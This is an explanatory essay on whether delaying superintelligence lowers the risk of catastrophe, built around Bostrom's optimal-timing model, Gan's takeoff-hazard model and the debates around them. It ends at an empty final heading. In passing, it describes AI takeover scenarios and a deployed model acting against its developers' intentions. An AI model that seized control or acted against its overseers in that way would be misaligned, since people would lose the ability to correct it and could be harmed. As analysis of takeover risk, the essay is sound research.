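# Does delaying AI produce better successors or postpone the same gamble?

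## What a delay is supposed to improve

AI succession is the possibility that artificial intelligence takes over from humanity as the main shaper of the future. Most writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically every kind of intellectual work. One such system, or a civilisation of them, would be humanity's successor if it gained lasting control over the decisions that matter. It could take control by force, or people could gradually delegate tasks to it until they can no longer take any of them back. Some people would hand over control on purpose. Calling an AI a successor therefore leaves open whether its arrival would be good.

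Whether to hold such systems back is now a practical policy question. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. The group does not expect people to prevent superintelligence for good, but wants them to slow it down so that the world is ready. A delay can be a pause, which stops progress, or pacing, which slows it. Both have downsides and achieve little unless the AI that arrives late is likely to be better than the AI that would have arrived early.

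### What could follow humanity

Building the most capable AI could produce a successor worth having, one whose future contains things that matter, such as conscious lives that go well. It could also lead to a worthless future, which survives and expands but contains little or nothing of value. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a superintelligence whose goal is to count the digits of pi. Programmers would find that goal much easier to write down than human flourishing, and an AI that pursued it without limit could still have reason to cover the Earth with mines and power plants. The remaining possibility is that nothing succeeds humanity at all. An AI might set off a war or a plague and then break down for want of anyone to maintain it, or an asteroid might strike before anyone finishes building it. (People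 may also keep control of very capable AI. Then there is no succession, and the future is worth whatever they make of it.)

Successor quality is the expected value of the future a successor would bring about, with each possible outcome's value weighted by its probability. The best future a successor could bring scores 1, and a worthless future or no successor scores 0. If there is a 50 percent chance of a successor worth 0.9, a 30 percent chance of a worthless future and a 20 percent chance of no successor, successor quality is 0.45. If a delay moved 20 percentage points from the worthless future to the good successor, quality would rise to 0.63, but the chance that nothing survives would still be 20 percent. A delay could therefore do a great deal of good without making extinction any less likely. A future full of suffering would score below zero, which widens the range of possible scores.

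Writers on delay usually work with the probability of a catastrophe rather than successor quality, and they define catastrophe differently. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. An AI civilisation that flourished after the last human had died need not fall under that definition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Gan, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which would include such a civilisation. Research that keeps AI under control directly lowers the probability of catastrophe as Gan defines it, but it raises successor quality only to the extent that controlled AI is also valuable AI, which some people doubt.

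### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom made the standard estimate of the losses from delay, which arise because stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, holds about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could use one star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. On those figures the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once, so each century of delay in settling it loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind has a life to lose, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still got a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

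Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed, although these numbers taken alone seem to favor going as fast as possible. A catastrophe loses the whole future, while a delay loses only part of it. Let p be the catastrophe probability, T the number of years for which the resources last and D the years of delay. The expected value of the future is then proportional to (1 − p)(T − D). If T is one billion years and p is 1 percent, a delay that removed the risk would be justified up to D = 10 million years. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 19 would justify a slightly longer delay, a little over 12 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom could say that a single percentage point of risk reduction outweighs a delay of "over 10 million years".

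According to an entry on astronomical waste at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the universe is about ten billion years old and its usable resources seem to be decaying by no more than about one part in ten billion a year. At that rate, a decade's delay would lose at most about a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe would lose a thousandth in expectation.

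None of this shows that delay reduces risk. Bostrom's comparison gives only the amount of delay that a given reduction in risk would justify. More safety research this year can cut risk without any delay, and a century's delay can leave the risk unchanged. If T is a billion years, waiting a million years without changing the odds would lose a thousandth of the future and gain nothing. On the same assumptions, though, a year's delay would make up for the wasted starlight if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by only about one part in a billion.

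Background risk, the yearly chance that civilisation ends in some other way while AI is delayed, is a bigger drawback of waiting than lost starlight. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten human extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. Even that upper limit is more than a thousand times the yearly loss of starlight, and nuclear war and engineered disease add to the risk. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) would take about one percentage point off the risk from AI. If he is right, natural dangers are too small to be a reason not to wait. But his figure is a guess from 2022, and the human-made dangers are much harder to estimate.

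Some people think those dangers are larger than they look. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats the risk of staying in a world without advanced AI as low compared with the risk of creating it. Kenzi Amodei objects to this in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's 2015 notes on the book. Amodei argues that because we see no alien civilisation among some 10²² detectable stars, something must stop nearly all of those stars from producing a civilisation that spreads. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, since an AI that colonised the galaxies would itself be visible. It would more likely be some danger that comes before AI, and delay would prolong our exposure to it. The argument is fragile, since the obstacle may lie in the past, for instance at the origin of life, and an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet.

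The calculation changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The background risk is then ordinary death. Bostrom noted in 2003 that extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of these people, a terrible but not astronomical loss, and that if advanced technology could greatly extend their lives, they would have to weigh safety against speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) builds a full timing model on this view, using a background figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

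### Better odds, or the same lottery later

Under the falling-odds hypothesis, the probability of catastrophe declines with time because researchers learn how to align AI and how to detect when alignment fails. Under the fixed-odds hypothesis, the probability is the same no matter when somebody builds the system, as would be true if, for example, only the finished system could reveal whether its makers had aligned it.

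Suppose that building AI now carries a 20 percent chance of extinction or a worthless future, that any other outcome is worth 1, and that the background risk to civilisation is 0.1 percent a year. Building now has an expected value of 0.80. Suppose also that waiting ten years cuts the 20 percent to 10. Civilisation has about a 0.99 chance of surviving those ten years, so waiting has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89, because the better odds add far more than the background risk takes away.

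If the risk instead stays at 20 percent, building after the same ten years is worth 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, compared with 0.80 for building now. Civilisation has run a decade of background risk to face the same gamble, and at the present rate some 620 million people have died in the meantime. To break even, the ten years of waiting only have to lower the risk from 20 percent to about 19.2. On the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist later, a small reduction in risk is therefore enough to justify the delay. The person-affecting view requires a much larger reduction, because on that view the background risk is hundreds of millions of deaths rather than a one percent chance of losing everything.

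If the odds of disaster are 20 percent whenever the system is built, the only way to avoid that risk is never to build it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point about dangerous experiments in general. A society can avoid later experiments by stopping for good, but only changing their dates leaves the probability of disaster the same. Stopping for good is also dangerous, and Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a heart patient who is considering a risky operation but is also in danger without it. It makes sense for the patient to wait if a better surgeon is on the way.

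### Danger by the month and danger by the step

Whether a slower pace helps depends partly on how the danger arises. State risks come from being in a certain state and grow for as long as it lasts. For example, the chance of an asteroid strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Step risks come from the transition to a new state. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry traces this distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. McAleese's example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence, where the danger spikes once and then stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or a friendly superintelligence can prevent others.

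Gan applies the distinction to AI development. State hazard is danger that accumulates for every month a given AI system exists. A company's model that works unsupervised on the internet has more chances to act against its developers' intentions in twelve months than in six. Step hazard is danger that comes from each advance to a stronger system, regardless of how quickly developers make it. A company that trains a much more capable model does not know beforehand what that model will do, and delaying the training from January to March does not change that if the company learns nothing in between. Gan compares the two hazards to those of a mountain expedition, where climbers face one risk for each day they spend at high altitude and another for each stretch they climb.

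Slowing down spreads the same advances over more time. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose the advance from one generation of AI to the most capable kind carries a total step hazard of 0.20, and state hazard is a constant 0.005 a month. Over 18 months the total is 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, a catastrophe probability of 25 percent. Over 36 months it is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38, or 32 percent. The slower pace raises the risk because it doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A full pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the systems already in use keep adding state hazard, and the remaining steps still lie ahead when the pause ends.

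This assumes that nobody learns anything during the extra time. If safety research in the extra 18 months halved both hazards, the 36-month total would fall to 0.19 and the probability to 17 percent. A cut of about a quarter would only make the slower programme as safe as the faster one. Gan calls the strength of this effect the productivity of safety research and notes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

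Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the case against slowing furthest. In their model, the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels, so faster progress lowers it if survival is possible at all. In the later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that standing still is not safe once any risky technology exists, so the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. They also give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology. The danger is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks as those protections improve. Slow technological growth then leaves some chance of long-term survival, but fast enough growth leaves none. Their conclusion in favour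 of speed therefore holds when safety advances along with technology, but it can reverse when safety takes time that faster technological progress doesn't shorten.

For AI, then, the case for delay depends on what would happen during the wait. One question is whether safety research lowers the danger, and by what fraction each month. Researchers may be able to do that work on the systems they have, or they may have to build the dangerous ones first to study them. The easy gains may run out, and some risk may remain however long people wait. If chip makers and programmers carry on through a pause, capability may jump when it ends and undo part of the gain. The case also depends on how long governments could hold a pause before a rival caught up, and whether they would use the time well. More time might teach people which successors are worth having, or they might face the same choice later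 with no better idea of what to aim for.

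## How long it pays to wait if the risk falls steadily

The simplest assumption about safety research is that it removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. In 2026 Bostrom used this assumption to calculate how long a delay would be best for the people now alive. The catastrophe in his model is human extinction, so even a good successor would count as a failure if it killed everyone.

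### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He then assumes that superintelligence, if it didn't kill us, would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the current rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

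A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97.1 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good as life today.

### The best time to launch

Companies and governments can also launch later, when the risk is lower. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The probability that a launch kills everyone is p₀ today and falls by a fraction g each year. Written as a continuous rate, that fall is r = −ln(1 − g), so after t years the probability is P = p₀e^(−rt). The average person's expected remaining life, if the launch comes after t years, is

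E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Expected life peaks where the derivative of E(t) is zero. Differentiating, and dividing out the common factor e^(−m₀t)/m₁, leaves

m₁ − m₀(1 − P) + rP = 0

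The term rP is what another year of research gains, and m₀(1 − P) is what people lose by dying before a launch that would have saved them. The small m₁ stands for the ordinary life they live in the meantime. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Setting p₀e^(−rt) equal to P* and taking logarithms gives Bostrom's formula for the best wait:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

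If the logarithm is zero or negative, the risk is already low enough and the best time is now. The starting risk doesn't affect P*, only how long it takes to get down to P*. When research achieves nothing and r is zero, P* is 97.1 percent, the same as the now-or-never threshold.

Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and launching immediately gives an expected life of 700 years. If research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, P* is 69 percent, so the best choice is to launch at once. Waiting ten years would only lower the risk to 45 percent, and 22 percent of the people now alive would die in that time. Expected life would fall to about 606 years.

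If research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, P* is 32 percent, the best wait is 8.8 years, and expected life rises to 774 years. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, the risk at launch is about 3 percent, and expected life is about 1,230 years.

So the wait is short when progress is very slow and short again when it is very fast. From a 50 percent start, anything slower than about 2.3 percent a year isn't worth waiting for, because people die faster than their odds improve. The wait then lengthens as progress speeds up, to a maximum of 9.6 years at around 7.5 percent a year. Beyond that it shrinks, because although faster research makes it worth holding out for a lower risk, the risk gets there sooner. Long waits require a very high starting risk and slow progress. From 95 percent, with 1 percent progress a year, the best wait is 31.4 years.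 (Bostrom's table has 14.3, an error that a reader found by recomputing it.)

The figure of 1,400 years affects the timing much less than it affects the now-or-never choice. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that the figure was arbitrary and that a million years would make an immediate launch best in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. But with 5 percent progress, raising it to a million years changes P* only from 32 to 33 percent and the best wait from 8.8 to 8.2 years. The length of the extra life largely cancels out because people lose nearly all of it whether they die before the launch or are killed by it.

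In the model the launch eventually comes, although another reader suspected that people who repeated the calculation each year would keep finding that they should wait. P* stays the same while the risk falls towards it, so anyone who repeats the 5 percent calculation after three years finds 5.8 years left to wait. But Bostrom thinks real postponement could go on indefinitely, for instance if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry.

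### Discounting, better lives and caution

The table gives the waiting times Bostrom finds best when the starting risk is 50 percent. Each column adds an assumption to those in the column on its left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | 3 percent discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once | 4.4 years |
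| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

A discount rate makes a year of life count for less the later it comes. At 3 percent, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. People then have much more to lose relative to what they could gain, so the now-or-never threshold falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. As a result, the wait at 1 percent progress rises from zero to 29 years.

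The prospect of a better life after launch, however, favors launching sooner, because each year of delay is spent in worse conditions. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future also becomes a reason to hurry. But once the future is much better than the present, further improvement hardly changes the best launch date, and what matters is the chance of reaching that future.

Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years if tails meant dying on the spot. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a standard curve from health economics, on which doubling the amount of life multiplies its value by about 1.7. This again lengthens the waits, but only modestly. A stronger dislike of risk can change the answer completely. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a social planner with ordinary economic risk aversion would accept a one-off risk of extinction only below 0.28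 percent. The acceptable risk also depends on the benefits. According to Bostrom, far more risk is acceptable in a 2024 model by the economist Jones if AI lowers death rates as well as speeding up growth.

### How fast people die while they wait

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who was writing in a personal capacity, thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is much too high, since about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year, using the lower death rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 9 years to about 29 and cuts the risk at launch from 32 percent to about 12. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 26 years, whereas with Bostrom's rate it is best to launch at once.

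Neither rate is right for the whole period. A constant 0.75 percent would mean that people now alive had another 133 years to live on average. The world's population is young, so few of them will die next year, but their death rate will climb as they age. Bostrom's rate matches their average remaining life, and Carlsmith's matches their deaths in the next few years. In the 5 percent case, the best wait is therefore between 9 and 29 years, and Bostrom's waits are probably too short even on his own view of whose interests count.

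The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the same 5 percent assumptions, it is now for somebody with ten years left to live and about 15 years away for somebody with sixty. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay. The best delay would be significantly longer if life beyond about seventy added little, but Bostrom rejects that view. He argues that old age seems worth little now because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might remove.

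Some people object that anyone who wants to live to see the future can have their body frozen and wait. Carlsmith replies that even a 50 percent chance of revival would at most halve the death rate in the calculation, and he thinks the real chance is well below that.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Carlsmith's larger complaint is that leaving out future generations is "a morally glaring omission". For them, the cost of delay is the background risk to civilisation. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. Let b be the background existential risk per year. The chance that civilisation lasts until the launch and that the launch then succeeds is

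e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Waiting raises this chance as long as the probability of a successful launch grows, in proportion, by more than b a year. That condition is rP/(1 − P) > b, and it stops holding when the risk has fallen to

P* = b/(b + r)

This is Bostrom's threshold with the background risk to civilisation in place of the death rate of individuals, and without the small correction for m₁. It is much lower than Bostrom's because civilisations die out much more rarely than people do.

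Carlsmith puts the background risk at 0.1 percent a year, rounding up an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that comes to about 6 percent over a century. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls each year by 5 percent of its current level, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2.5 percentage points, while that year's background risk lowers the chance of success by only about 0.05 points. Waiting stays worthwhile for about 64 years, by which time the risk at launch is about 2 percent. This result and the others in the table below come from putting 0.1 percent into the formula, and neither Binder nor Carlsmith gives them.

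| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait and risk at launch, existing people only | Best wait and risk at launch, future people included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none, 50 percent | 170 years, 9 percent |
| 5 percent | 8.8 years, 32 percent | 64 years, 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years, 19 percent | 38 years, 0.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years, 3.4 percent | 8.4 years, 0.1 percent |

At 5 percent progress, the best launch date for civilisation is 55 years later than the best date for people now alive. Waiting the full 64 years gives civilisation a 92 percent chance of success, against 68 percent for a launch after 8.8 years. But the wait would cut the average expected life of people now alive from 774 years to about 312, because about four in five of them would die before the launch.

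How much the ethical dispute matters depends on r. If research halves the risk every year, the launch dates favoured by the two views are less than five years apart, and a government could satisfy both reasonably well. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, one view favours launching today and the other waiting until the end of the next century. People who disagree about the launch date may therefore agree about ethics and differ only over how fast safety improves.

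Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years would be worthwhile, and perhaps quite a bit more, in a world that could start and stop one sensibly, but he doesn't argue for 64 years. On his figures, a further year is worth it if it lowers the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he considers easy to achieve for some years but perhaps not for decades. The case for waiting 64 years depends on research removing 5 percent of the remaining risk each year for six decades, and on some of the risk not being permanent.

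The background risk could also be higher than 0.1 percent a year. Carlsmith worries that AI will make biological weapons easier to build faster than defences improve. At 0.5 percent a year, the best wait in the 5 percent case drops from 64 years to 34, and the risk at launch rises to 9 percent. But superintelligence might not remove the other dangers, in which case waiting does less harm than in the model.

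Counting future people doesn't justify waiting for certainty either. Carlsmith criticises people who would want a pause even if the risk were 1 percent or less, or who would lift one only after something like a formal proof of safety. If research cuts the risk from AI by 5 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation facing a 1 percent risk from AI should launch, because another year of research would lower that risk by only 0.05 percentage points while adding about 0.1 points of background risk.

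### Is it fair to count only the living?

Bostrom also published his paper on the forum LessWrong, where most of the argument was about the people he had left out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out.

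Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view, all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics. He thinks it is worth working out separately, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also argued that it is closer than the impersonal view to how societies behave, since governments spend far more on the people they already have than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave their successors large debts. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end.

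One defender of Bostrom replied that if each of more than 10²³ possible future people counts for something, the billions now alive barely matter, and a moral theory with that result isn't worth taking seriously. This is a good argument against letting the impersonal view decide everything, but it doesn't support giving future people no weight.

The short waits in Bostrom's basic model depend on giving no weight to future people, and even a modest weight lengthens them a great deal. A reader rebuilt the model and asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people still expected to live about another thousand years. With a 50 percent starting risk and 5 percent progress, the wait grew from 9 years to about 22,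 and the risk at launch fell from 32 percent to 16.

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the model also leaves out much of what living people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concerns for family roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while children may want an earlier one to save their parents. That may work for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should go on, which Bostrom agreed belongs in an analysis he had put off.

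In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom raises a related objection. He doubts that people would accept these gambles. He says the average person, offered a thousand years of life in return for some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would refuse incredulously even if that chance were only 1 percent. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk, and he faults Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by separating the analysis from the decision, as when a surgeon works out the odds of an operation and leaves the choice to the patient. But unlike a patient who refuses surgery, someone who refuses a launch cannot avoid the risk.

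### Launching at 32 percent

Many people would find a 32 percent chance of killing everyone unacceptable whatever the formula's result, and one reader of Bostrom's paper tried to show why. The reader compared a launch that has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill a random 32 percent of people and give everyone else the long life. The two are equal in Bostrom's model, which measures risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the second launch, because the survivors can have descendants. Yet almost everyone would think it monstrous to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer, so the reader concluded that the gamble must be at least as bad.

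Bostrom replied that the model shows only that taking such a risk raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that some people object to the inequality between those who die and those who live.

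The distinction between killing people and exposing them to a risk does weaken the comparison, since most people accept it in ordinary life. Societies permit cars although they know that thousands will die in them, and no one may shoot the same number of pedestrians to make travel faster. However, drivers and pedestrians mostly share in the benefits and have some say in the rules, and a car crash doesn't end the species. The distinction is a reason to treat the gamble as less bad than the massacre, but neither it nor Bostrom's first reply settles whether a 32 percent risk is tolerable. His model finds the launch date that gives the longest expected life, so a society that also wants to limit the chance of losing everything would need to add that limit separately. At 5 percent progress, for example, a society that refused to launch above a 5 percent risk would wait 45 years.

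### An assumed rate

All of these results assume a value for r, the fraction of extinction risk that a year of safety research removes. No one has measured it. The other main inputs have some evidence behind them, at least for the period before launch. Life tables give the death rates, and the record of past wars and disasters bears on the background risk, though it is hard to interpret. Bostrom's tables use values of r from zero to 99 percent a year. His more elaborate models let the rate change over time and add safety tests, but he chooses those rates too.

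Small errors in the estimated rate at which risk falls can reverse the conclusion about whether to wait. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is 2 percent of the risk if it starts at 50 percent. At that rate, Bostrom's model favours launching at once. If the true rate is twice that, 4 percent a year, the best wait is more than seven years. On the impersonal view, the same doubling shortens the best wait from about 117 years to about 74.

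## What a month of safety research buys, early and late

In Bostrom's timing formula, each year of safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. In practice, a month of research may achieve much more at some stages of AI development than at others, and waiting may also be more dangerous at some stages. Gan built both possibilities into a model of a single leading AI company. The model starts when the company has what the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of software engineering without help. It ends when the company has an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this "takeoff period" lasts 18 months. The model counts a catastrophe (a loss of human control) only if it happens during this period.

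### Safety knowledge as a stock

Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which includes methods for aligning AI systems, seeing what happens inside them and testing them. What researchers learn on one system makes every later system safer too. Let F be the capability of the company's best system, running from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and let F′ be the speed at which it is rising. The hazard per month is then

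λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard of operating a system of capability F for a month. The term k(F) × F′ is the step hazard of developing a stronger one, which drops to zero when development stops. Knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, so each 0.69 added to S halves the danger.

The company in Gan's worked example uses half of its computing power for research into stronger AI, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Capability rises slowly for about a year and then quickly, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next system and the company's computing power doubles every six months. Capability passes through the upper half of its range in the last three months. Even with the safety knowledge the company gains, the hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters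 of the total danger falls in those last three months.

### The value of a month

Suppose the company stops developing stronger AI for a month and carries on with safety research. Only state hazard remains. Let w be the danger of standing still for that month, m the knowledge that a month of research adds, and A the total hazard still ahead before the takeoff period ends. The new knowledge removes a fraction of roughly m from everything still ahead, so the month reduces total hazard by

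mA − w

A pause therefore pays when there is a lot of danger ahead, research is productive and the current system is fairly safe.

The example's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent, equivalent to a total hazard of 1.386. Gan sets m at 0.086, meaning that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and the state hazard of the first system comes out at about 0.002 a month. A month of pause at the start then reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

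The same month is worth less later on, as the table shows. Gan gives the first row, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Months since the Automated Coder | Later hazard removed (mA) | Danger of standing still (w) | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of another month of research turns negative just before month 16. By then the existing system is dangerous enough that running it for another month does more harm than the research does good, and there is less danger left for new knowledge to prevent.

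The model leaves out the ordinary deaths that dominate Bostrom's calculation, but they matter little in this example. His death rate of one in forty a year is about 0.002 a month, so if losing control killed everyone, counting those deaths would lower the value of the first month only from 0.117 to 0.115.

Each month of a pause has less danger left to reduce than the month before, so a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total hazard only about 7.5 times as much as its first month does. The hazard falls by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 40 percent.

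The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to the model, not a finding. The AI Futures Project guessed that the chance of catastrophe would drop to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan chose to represent that policy as a 12-month pause, then calculated how fast research would have to be for the pause to have this effect, which gave the 8.3 percent.

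This rate is also very optimistic compared with earlier guesses. McAleese guessed a reduction of one percentage point a year, whereas the reduction in this example is 35. The model would match McAleese's guess if research removed only about 0.4 percent of later hazard a month, a twentieth of Gan's figure.

### If research is weaker than assumed

The next table shows what the same 12-month pause achieves at other rates. Only the 40 percent result comes from Gan. The others are new calculations with his equation, all assuming a 75 percent risk at full speed.

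| Productivity of research | Later hazard removed per month | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Twice Gan's figure | 15.8 percent | 17 percent |
| Gan's figure | 8.3 percent | 40 percent |
| Half | 4.2 percent | 57 percent |
| A quarter | 2.1 percent | 67 percent |
| Zero | none | 76 percent |

If research achieves nothing, the pause slightly raises the risk, because the company spends a year exposed to a somewhat dangerous system. (This assumes that its computing power doesn't grow during the pause; if it does, the result changes.) But an early pause breaks even if a month of research removes only about 0.17 percent of later hazard, a fiftieth of the assumed 8.3 percent. People who doubt the 8.3 percent therefore have a strong reason to expect a smaller benefit from an early pause, but only a weak reason to expect harm. The break-even point is so low because the example assumes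 that the first system is nearly harmless.

Holding the full-speed risk at 75 percent while making research weaker oddly implies that the systems themselves are less dangerous than before. Gan also tries keeping the systems as dangerous as they were and making research worse at protecting people from them. At half productivity, the full-speed risk then rises to 93.5 percent, because the company also learns less during development. The same pause would lower that to about 81 percent.

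A lower starting risk would change the argument less. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, a 12-month pause at the assumed rate of learning would reduce it to about 4 percent.

How the company uses its computing power during the pause matters about as much as how productive the research is. The 40 percent result assumes that safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power. If the company also gives it the half that used to go into developing stronger AI, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast and the pause leaves a risk of 15 percent. If the company instead gives all of its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, from watching the systems people already use, and the risk is about 57 percent. Giving safety research eleven times the computing power only about doubles the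 rate of learning because Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn takes no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns, and both assumptions are also guesses.

### Pausing at the start or later

Researchers may learn more from a later pause because they can study stronger systems, and what they learn may stay useful for longer because fewer new systems will follow to make it outdated. But a later pause can't prevent dangers that have already passed, and it means pausing when a more dangerous system already exists. Gan compared start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research computing power into safety, then follows its original path a year late.

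| Research productivity by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

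Pausing immediately is the best option, or tied for best, in every case but the last. Even when research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades, waiting until month nine lowers the remaining risk by only three points, from about 30 percent to 27.

A threefold rise in research productivity doesn't change the best date by itself, for two reasons. A year of intensive research at the start already removes about 89 percent of the later hazard, so more productive research has little left to remove. Productivity also rises with capability, and most of the rise in capability comes at the very end, when pausing is too dangerous. By month nine the company has covered less than a fifth of the capability range, and its research is only about 20 percent more productive than at the start.

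The case for a later pause is clearer when takeoff is slower. When Gan stretches the takeoff period to 36 months, the best time to start the pause in the last case moves to month 26, and the pause lowers the risk by 50 points instead of 43.8. If half of the knowledge fades but productivity doesn't rise, the best start moves from month 2 to month 21, though waiting that long gains only about one point. A slow takeoff is therefore some reason to wait, but in these examples starting too early reduces the benefit by a few points at most.

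The comparison is limited because research productivity starts at the same level in all four cases. The argument for waiting is strongest for someone who thinks early research achieves almost nothing, and a threefold rise doesn't represent that view. The model also starts late. "Month 0" comes after an AI has taken over all of software engineering, so even Gan's earliest pause is far later than the one many people wanted in 2023.

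### The safety windfall

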